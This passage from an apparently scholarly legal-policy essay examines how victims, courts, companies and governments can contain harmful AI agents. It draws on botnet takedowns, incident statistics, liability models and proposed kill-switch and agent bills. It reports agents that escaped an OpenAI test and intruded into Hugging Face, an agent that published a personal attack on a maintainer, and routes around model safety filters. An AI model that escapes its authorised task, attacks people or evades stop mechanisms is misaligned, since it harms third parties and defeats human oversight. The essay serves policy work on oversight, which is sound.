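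The command stopped Coreflood only until someone restarted the computer, so the substitute servers had to keep sending it. On 23 April, the U.S. Government (2011) asked the court in *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* to extend the order for about a month, relying on undisputed sworn statements. It had sent the court papers to the defendants by email and courier and posted them online, but none of the defendants had responded. The court granted the extension. The FBI and the U.S. Marshals Service could enforce it, according to the Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*.

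By 22 April the number of daily contacts from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad. The government was sending no stop command abroad, so much of the decline probably had causes other than the command. Coreflood could no longer update itself, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up, and the FBI was warning victims. The count is a rough measure of infected computers, because a computer restarted several times a day makes several contacts.

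The government gave a clearer example of how the command itself helped. A hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the command had already stopped the program, staff could concentrate on repairs instead of rushing to prevent more data from leaking.

Coreflood was also easy to command. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that it was an old botnet and, unlike many newer ones, did not check who sent its commands.

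### What a court might order against an AI agent

An agent cannot be a defendant, but its operator can be, even if unidentified. Both American courts acted against unnamed people, and English courts can do the same. In *AMP v Persons Unknown* (2011), the High Court ordered unidentified people not to distribute intimate images from a woman's missing phone.

An order like the one against Waledac could work well against an agent that uses a commercial model. The agent's program contacts the model for instructions, much as an infected computer contacts a control server. A court could order the model provider to stop answering requests from one account, and the program would soon run out of instructions. This would not work if the operator ran the model on its own servers.

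An order like the one against Coreflood could let a victim answer an agent's requests with text that makes it halt. Without an order, that text might count as a damaging command under the CFAA. But the Coreflood court gave this power to the government, under close limits, and a court might not give it to a private company. Coreflood also did nothing useful for the owners of the infected computers, whereas an agent may have legitimate customers, so a court would want to know what else halting the agent would interrupt.

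The reason for acting without notice is also weaker against a careless operator than against criminals, because a careless operator will probably want to stop its agent. A victim who knows who the operator is should expect a judge to ask why it hasn't called the operator.

Time is a more serious obstacle. Courts issued both botnet orders within about a day of the applicants filing their papers, but Waledac took months to investigate, and Coreflood had been running for nearly a decade. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted less than five days. Perez observes that even if a court acts fast, a victim still needs time to detect a threat, find a way to stop it and prepare an application. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, similarly doubts that conventional enforcement will work against agents that operate at such speed and scale. An order is therefore more useful against an agent that keeps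 returning than against one that can finish its work within hours.

A host may also be in another country. The Coreflood order applied only to computers in the United States, and the government had to ask the Estonian authorities to seize servers in Estonia. Courts disagree about how far their orders should reach. The Supreme Court of Canada has upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a data-protection case.

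### The Conficker Working Group

Companies can also work together without going to court. The Conficker worm began spreading between computers in November 2008. Each day an infected computer generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. Conficker's author could take control of millions of machines by registering just one of those addresses.

Researchers could work out the lists in advance, so Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that register web addresses formed a group to register or block the addresses before the author could use them. The author responded with a new version that generated 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April 2009. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with organisations in more than 100 countries. ICANN (2010) published a chronology of the containment work, which lasted nearly a year.

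The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, reports that the working group's members thought their greatest success was keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the botnet. They saw not cleaning the infected computers as their greatest failure, because millions still carried early versions of the worm. The author also updated nearly a million computers to a newer version despite the blocking. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* adds that the working group never established who the author was.

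The study relies on interviews with 15 members of the group, and core members commented on the draft and helped write its recommendations. Their criticisms are probably more reliable than their view of their own success, which may be generous because nobody knows what the botnet's author would have done with it.

Participation was voluntary. Perez quotes a member who said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything", because people who objected would leave. Cooperation from ICANN and most of the national registries made this less of a problem. If one large registry had refused, the author could have used its addresses, wasting the others' work. Members recommended hiring two or three staff to coordinate the volunteers and setting up an official channel for warning the government, instead of relying on personal contacts.

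A similar coalition against an AI agent would include cloud companies, model providers and the services that agents use. It could connect separate incidents quickly. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were dealing with the same agents only because OpenAI happened to ask about some credentials. But the Conficker group could block addresses in advance because the worm was predictable. A coalition couldn't do that with an agent that chooses each step as it goes. It would have to react to each move, and a member that took a day to answer could undo the others' work.

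### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study of recorded incidents gives some idea of how often these routes succeed. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near harm involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 from the same summaries and news reports. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

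Somebody or something stopped the system in 241 of these incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Hosts and courts together account for 75 stops, about 6% of all incidents. Only 13 of the court orders rested on private law, such as tort or contract. In one, an Italian court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders was discriminatory. Most of the other orders rested on public law, as when a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Neither case resembles an emergency application against an intruder.

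The total is low partly because of how Perez defines a stop. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete.

Perez also asked what was missing when a stop had been possible but nobody had been able to carry one out. Across all systems, it was usually legal authority, which was missing in 506 cases, while technology was missing in 126. For agents, technology was missing in 30 cases and legal authority in 5. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to show whether victims of agents on other people's computers need better tools more than better law. Perez also describes this breakdown as exploratory because it was not in the preregistered plan.

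The classifications are uncertain too. The two models' classifications matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These scores can be low despite high agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez settled the disagreements under rules fixed beforehand. He also checked 24 difficult cases in which the classifications had matched, and changed five.

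The study contains very little evidence on stops by third parties. It classifies stops by how they happened, so a cut-off by a cloud provider counts the same whether a victim asked for it or the provider noticed the problem itself. The database also depends on public reports, and a company that quietly blocks an agent before it does any damage has little reason to publish one. Perez's data ends two months before the July intrusion, in which the victim removed the agents itself.

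## Legal rules that would help or hinder containment by many separate parties

When Hugging Face shut out the July agents, it may also have protected companies whose systems the agents could have reached next, and those companies didn't have to pay for the work. If Hugging Face had cut off a harmless paying customer by mistake, it would have faced any legal claim alone. Lawmakers who want many separate parties to contain harmful agents have to correct this imbalance without rewarding companies that act carelessly or use security as a pretext for hurting a rival.

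### How liability affects the decision to stop an agent

Suppose a data service has promised access to its customers' agents, and one customer's agent starts sending strange requests. The service has no time to find out whether the agent is harmful. If it is, it will do $10,000 of damage to the service and then use what it has learned to do $90,000 of damage to other companies. If it is harmless, cutting it off will cost its operator $20,000.

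If there is a 40% chance that the agent is harmful, cutting it off prevents $40,000 of harm on average and causes $12,000, so the service should act. If the chance is only 5%, cutting it off prevents $5,000 of harm and causes $19,000, so the service should leave it alone. The break-even point is about 17%.

| Rule | Chance of harm at which the service acts | Decision at 40% | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
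| Lowest total loss for everyone | Above about 17% | Cut off | Leave alone |
| Service pays for every mistake | Above about 67% | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Service never pays | Any chance at all | Cut off | Cut off |

A service that must pay the full cost of every mistake receives only a tenth of the benefit of stopping an agent. At 40%, stopping the agent would save the service an average of $4,000 but leave it owing an average of $12,000, so it lets the agent continue.

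Complete immunity has the opposite effect, because the service loses nothing by cutting off any agent that looks slightly odd. It also protects a service that blocks an agent without suspecting anything is wrong. If the agent belongs to a rival and blocking it wins the service $5,000 of sales, the service will block it even though the operator loses $20,000.

A rule that made the service pay only for unreasonable stops could produce the right decisions if courts counted the danger to other companies. A court that considered only the service's own $10,000 would call a stop at a 40% chance of harm unreasonable. Judges would also have to estimate the chance of harm after learning that the agent was harmless, and knowing this would make the original suspicion look weaker than it was.

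### What holds defenders back now

The law already leaves companies fairly free to block agents on their own systems. They are less sure what else they may do, because courts have not settled whether any privilege applies under the CFAA, and the 2015 Act may soon expire. Containment also takes longer when an agent's operator is unknown. Hugging Face could not ask OpenAI to stop its agents while it did not know whose they were.

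When Hugging Face tried to work out what the agents had done, its staff first sent records of the attack to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that the filters could not distinguish a company responding to an attack from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. The switch also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on the company's own machines.

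Hugging Face did not name the providers, and none appears to have publicly explained the refusals. Such filters generally exist because a model good at finding and exploiting software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. According to Perez, Anthropic dealt with this problem in June 2026 by releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and giving a version with fewer safeguards to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Hugging Face said it was reporting its experience to the providers that had refused its requests, but it is unclear whether any changed their filters as a result.

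Governments may push providers towards stricter filters. The government pointed to a method of bypassing the safeguards when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw both models that month. Anthropic restored access after training a filter that blocked the method. A provider that relaxed its filters for companies under attack might fear a similar order. Axios reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, which could remove the alternative Hugging Face used.

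A rule requiring large providers to approve incident responders in advance would help, because a company under attack would not have to prove its identity during the emergency. The best objection is that someone could steal an approved account and use it to plan the next intrusion. Providers could let these accounts analyse attacks but not write new attack code, although the two tasks overlap. Small companies are unlikely to apply before they need help, so the rule should also let approved security firms act for them.

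### Labels that identify agents and operators

Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed a software equivalent of the markings and registry that Froomkin and Colangelo propose for robots. Their identifiers for individual running AI systems would let anyone dealing with a system look up information about it. Kolt likewise argues that governing agents will require new infrastructure to make them visible and support liability.

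An agent's identifier could let people report the agent without revealing who operates it, as a number plate lets a witness report a car without knowing who owns it. A registry of agents could pass urgent messages to the operator immediately but reveal the operator's name only on evidence of harm. This would protect people who have good reasons for anonymity, such as a journalist using an agent to investigate a company.

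Harmful operators will not label their agents honestly, and an agent that escapes its operator's control may lose its label or use somebody else's. The July agents worked from a program that belonged to a Modal customer, so a label on that program would have pointed to the wrong company.

Labels would still help defenders by separating out much of the harmless traffic. In the earlier example of a website with a million agent sessions a month, 100 of them harmful, fewer than 2% of the detector's flags were correct. If 90% of the harmless sessions carried a valid label and none of the harmful ones did, the detector would flag 95 harmful and about 500 harmless sessions among those without labels, so about 16% of its flags would be correct. That is close to the point at which the data service should cut an agent off. The improvement would shrink if attackers stole the keys that prove a label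 is genuine.

Labels also make it easier to exclude competitors. For example, a label on Perplexity's shopping agent would have let Amazon block it. Operators of useful agents will resist labelling unless they get something in return, such as a right of access or a promise that sites will contact them before cutting off a labelled agent.

### Contact points and authenticated stop requests

A defender who can identify an agent's operator still needs someone there to respond. In the earlier example of an agent that corrupted $2,000 worth of records a minute, the operator needed 30 minutes to shut it down. Shutting it down in five minutes would reduce the possible loss from $60,000 to $10,000.

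The law could require operators to keep a working contact point whenever their agents are running. A large company can pay staff to watch it overnight, but a hobbyist can't. Small operators could instead let a program pause the agent when a suitable request arrives.

An automatic pause is dangerous if anyone can trigger it. The stranger who took control of an agent by copying its owner's display name needed no other proof of identity. Requiring a cryptographic signature, like those that Web Bot Auth adds to agents' requests, would have prevented the impersonation.

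Perez argues that a system should check both who sent a stop command and whether that person has the authority to require that stop. These checks should run independently of the agent. The agent should not be able to decide whether a valid command binds it, or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command. In practice, the program around the model could check the command's signature and pause the task without the model's input.

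A website has authority over its own system, so its signed request could safely make an agent leave the site. It has no authority over the agent's work for other people, so a request to pause the agent everywhere should go to the operator, with evidence. These limits also reduce the damage from a stolen key, because a thief could use it to send agents away from that website but not to delete the agents' files.

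Where an agent controls physical equipment, Perez wants the equipment to have a manual control that anyone present can use without credentials. This exception to his credential requirement makes sense because a person who presses a button stops one machine in front of them, whereas a forged message sent from another country could stop thousands of agents.

### A safe harbour for limited stops

A safe harbour is a statutory rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. One for stopping AI agents could protect a company that acted only on its own system, kept the agent's files, let the agent resume later, recorded its own actions, and promptly notified the operator or a public registry. Section 230(c)(2) is a partial precedent, but it protects restrictions on objectionable material and imposes no duty to notify anyone. The English rule on shooting dogs is a closer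 precedent for notification because it requires a report to the police within 48 hours.

The safe harbour would help the data service, which would otherwise be liable for a mistaken cut-off because it promised access. It would also help a company that knows a block will disrupt the operator's contracts, as LinkedIn knew when it blocked hiQ. The records and the notice would let the operator correct the mistake and let a court check whether the company had given the same explanation from the beginning.

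The strongest objection to the rule is that most of the stops it would protect are already lawful, so it would add little but paperwork. Courts might even infer wrongdoing from a company's failure to send a notice that no law had previously required. The statute should therefore state that it does not limit existing rights. It would then matter only to companies that face some real legal risk, which are the ones most likely to hesitate to stop an agent.

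The protection would disadvantage operators with a contractual right of access. Even if a company can restore an agent's session in a second, it can't undo the effects of a medicine order that arrived two days late because of the interruption. The protection should therefore end after a short period unless the company has found further evidence, and should not cover a company that knew people's safety depended on the agent.

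It should not cover entering a stranger's computer either. A company that makes a mistake there may harm somebody who had nothing to do with the dispute, whereas a mistake on its own system harms an agent that came to it.

### Compensating harmless operators and punishing pretexts

A safe harbour alone leaves the operator of a harmless agent to bear the loss. *Vincent v. Lake Erie* suggests that a company may act lawfully and still have to pay, but full payment would make the data service too cautious again. A common fund could solve this problem. The service receives a tenth of the benefit from stopping a harmful agent, so it should pay a tenth of the operator's loss when it stops a harmless one, with the fund covering the rest. It would then owe $2,000 for a mistake and would act whenever the chance of harm exceeded about 17%, which is also the best threshold for all parties combined.

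Real companies could not calculate their share that precisely, but they could pay a modest fixed part of each loss, and the fund could cover the rest. The companies that benefit from one another's vigilance could finance the fund.

An operator could also defraud a fund by designing an agent to look suspicious and claiming compensation whenever somebody stopped it. The fund should pay less, or nothing, if the operator hid the agent's identity or ignored a site's clear instructions.

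A contribution of $2,000 would not deter a rival that gains $5,000 from a block, so companies that invent a threat should pay the whole loss and a penalty. The penalty has to be large enough to make up for pretexts that nobody can prove. If a company gains $5,000, expects a court to recognise the pretext one time in four and would pay nothing besides the penalty, only a penalty above $20,000 will deter it.

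Bad faith is hard to prove. American copyright law makes people liable for knowingly making false claims in takedown notices, but those who sue over such notices have seldom won because they must prove what the sender actually believed. A severe penalty with a looser test would deter honest companies from stopping agents. A better rule would punish specific acts that leave evidence, such as forging a stop request, altering the log or describing an attack that never happened.

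### Making operators pay for defenders' work

Defenders also spend money when they are right. Suppose the data service has complete immunity but must spend $6,000 on an investigation before it can cut the agent off safely. At a 40% chance of harm, cutting the agent off has an expected saving to the service of only $4,000, so it will not investigate. If it could recover the $6,000 from the operator whenever the agent proved harmful, it would get back $2,400 on average, raising its expected benefit to $6,400 and making the investigation just worthwhile. If it could find and collect from only half of those operators, it would again not investigate. Requiring operators to reimburse defenders therefore works much better if agents are identifiable and operators have insurance.

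The CFAA may not help a defender recover these costs, because an operator that lost control of its agent may not have intended any access or damage. A separate duty on operators to pay defenders' reasonable costs would avoid disputes about intent and give operators a reason to test their agents carefully.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that a California law, AB 316, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy by itself as a defence. The law does not specify how to divide responsibility among users, developers and others. In a February 2026 case, a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to write and publish, and had not read the post before it appeared.

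Yao would use the record of instructions and actions to find where an agent departed from its authorised task. A defender has a record of what the agent did on the defender's system, but usually only the operator knows the agent's instructions. An operator that must pay defenders' costs should therefore also have to keep the full record and produce it in a dispute.

An agent's developer may share the blame with its operator. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes Christina Lee's argument that developers continue to influence agents after selling them, although agency law gives courts no clear basis for imposing certain duties on developers. A defender should be able to recover from the operator without first settling whether the developer is also liable, and the operator could then claim a share from the developer.

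Operators would mainly object that a company with poor security could send them an inflated bill. Limiting recovery to necessary work, and excluding improvements the company should have made anyway, would answer much of this objection. But a claim for payment does not stop an agent while it is running.

### What central control offers a third party

The alternative to spreading the work among many companies is to give operators and public authorities the power to stop agents. Perez found binding rules on stopping AI in seven instruments: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on AI. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system that is already running. California's much narrower rule requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer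 alters the licensed AI system so that it can no longer include the required disclosure of where its content came from.

The table compares the three laws that address running systems with two bills before Congress.

| Law or bill | Who could stop or exclude a system | What a third party could do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The firm using a high-risk system, or the person it assigns to oversee the system | Complain to an authority, which must take the complaint into account |
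| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, providers and users, when the head of a central agency asks them to prevent imminent harm to life or health | No express role |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers after a serious incident; state agencies can also require suspension | No express role |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A large AI company, including on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security | No express role |
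| AI AGENT Act (bill) | A large online platform, on its own interfaces | Refuse an agent access, if the third party is such a platform |

Perez criticises existing rules for relying on what the regulated company knows and ignoring bystanders. In July, for example, Hugging Face noticed the agents before OpenAI realised that they had left its test. The earliest warning would not have triggered a law that depends mainly on the developer's information.

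American reporting laws have a related weakness. Neither California's law nor New York's specifies what the authority that receives an incident report should do with it. Both require large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, although New York's rule does not take effect until January 2027.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. A draft of the bill covers companies that make AI systems available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It applies only to systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, suspend a particular account and shut the whole system down.

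The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that its agents were still taking part in a test. The government could have answered that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet. The draft says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment but does not say the same about other structured testing.

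Even if the bill had applied, Hugging Face could not have started the process itself. It could have told the department what it had seen, but the department would have had no duty to answer. The bill would also do little against an operator that runs a downloaded model on its own servers, because no large company could switch the model off.

The bill went to a House subcommittee, and Congress has not passed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Senator Kennedy planned a separate bill requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Senators from both parties told the Associated Press that no AI legislation was about to advance. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

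### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would let users appoint an agent to act for them on platforms with more than 50 million American customers. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

A platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, one that repeatedly helped with fraud or other malicious activity, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also set security standards and refuse agents under them, but it would then have to report its reasons to the FTC, notify the provider and allow time for a correction (provisionally 14 days), during which the agent could remain shut out. The provider could appeal, and the FTC could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or lacked support.

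These rules come closest to giving third parties a defined role, because the platform can act first and explain afterwards. But the bill would also require a platform to have a good reason for blocking an agent, whereas a platform that has promised nobody access can now usually do so without giving any reason. Because the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine, a platform with millions of users might admit a suspicious agent rather than risk a very large penalty.

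Smaller websites could still block agents, as they can now, but would gain no new protection. Under the draft, a federal standards agency would identify or write technical standards that could help these sites, including ways to verify an agent's identity and registration and to withdraw its permission immediately.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser, as Perplexity's does, or say who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. These are two of the hardest problems that courts have faced or are likely to face.

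### Perez's proposals

Perez would require whoever controls each place where an agent can run to maintain the ability to stop it. In an emergency, a public agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and the services that carry an agent's requests to halt a specified activity. Each order would give reasons, state the conditions for resuming the activity, limit disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still necessary. The parties affected could get a prompt review.

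A legal power to compel help would fix a serious weakness in voluntary coalitions such as the Conficker group, which had no such power. The parties would also agree on a plan before anyone deployed the agent, so they would not have to work out their roles during an attack. The main drawback would be having to maintain containment controls and plans for many agents that never cause trouble. An agency with power over shared infrastructure might also order too broad a halt.

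Perez proposes giving more weight to evidence from firms that use AI. A firm using a high-risk system in the European Union would report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time, instead of telling the provider first. If the firm provided credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Giving outside victims the same right to trigger an evaluation would fill a gap in the proposals, because a company under attack may have better evidence than anyone who uses the agent.

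Other proposals would limit the harm when attempts to stop an agent fail. The law could delay certain irreversible actions, for example by holding a money transfer before it becomes final or keeping deleted files recoverable. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without AI. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records, and individuals would have a right to store copies of important medical and financial records where an agent could not reach them. These measures would help third parties even if nobody identified the operator. A company that could recover its records would also have less reason to strike back by destroying somebody else's machine.

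### The case for leaving stops to operators and the state

Opponents of private stops worry that companies would act as police and judge in their own disputes. A government order under the Kill Switch Act would lead to an audit and a report to Congress, and a court could review the order. A company that quietly cuts off an agent may be accountable to no one. The operator also usually knows more than an outside company about how to stop its agent safely.

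These are strong reasons not to let private companies disable agents on other people's machines, but weaker reasons to make a company wait for an official before blocking an agent on its own system, since it is protecting its property and not punishing anybody. Waiting would also have worked badly in the July intrusion, because the agents spread through several of Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend.

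A more serious objection is that companies could use blocks to hurt competitors, even when they block agents only from their own systems. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* argues that independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid manipulative website designs. A platform that profits from those designs has a reason to call such an agent a security threat. A generous safe harbour would make this abuse easier, so it should exclude blocks made on a pretext and require a public record of refusals. If a platform's reports showed that it refused most rivals' agents but almost none of its partners', the FTC would know to investigate it.

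Separate companies may also cause a cascade if they copy one another's decisions. Suppose a pharmacy's harmless ordering agent uses 200 suppliers' websites, and each has a 1% chance of blocking it by mistake. If the sites decide independently, the agent will lose access to about two of them on average. If they all follow one shared blocklist with the same error rate, there is a 1% chance that the agent will lose all 200 at once. The average number of mistaken blocks is the same, but the agent can usually order elsewhere after losing two suppliers, while losing all 200 would leave it unable to order.

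Central control can cause the same kind of failure, as it did when Anthropic withdrew its two models from everyone in June. Companies that share warnings can reduce the danger by including the suspicious requests and the times they arrived, so that each recipient can compare them with its own records before deciding whether to block the agent.
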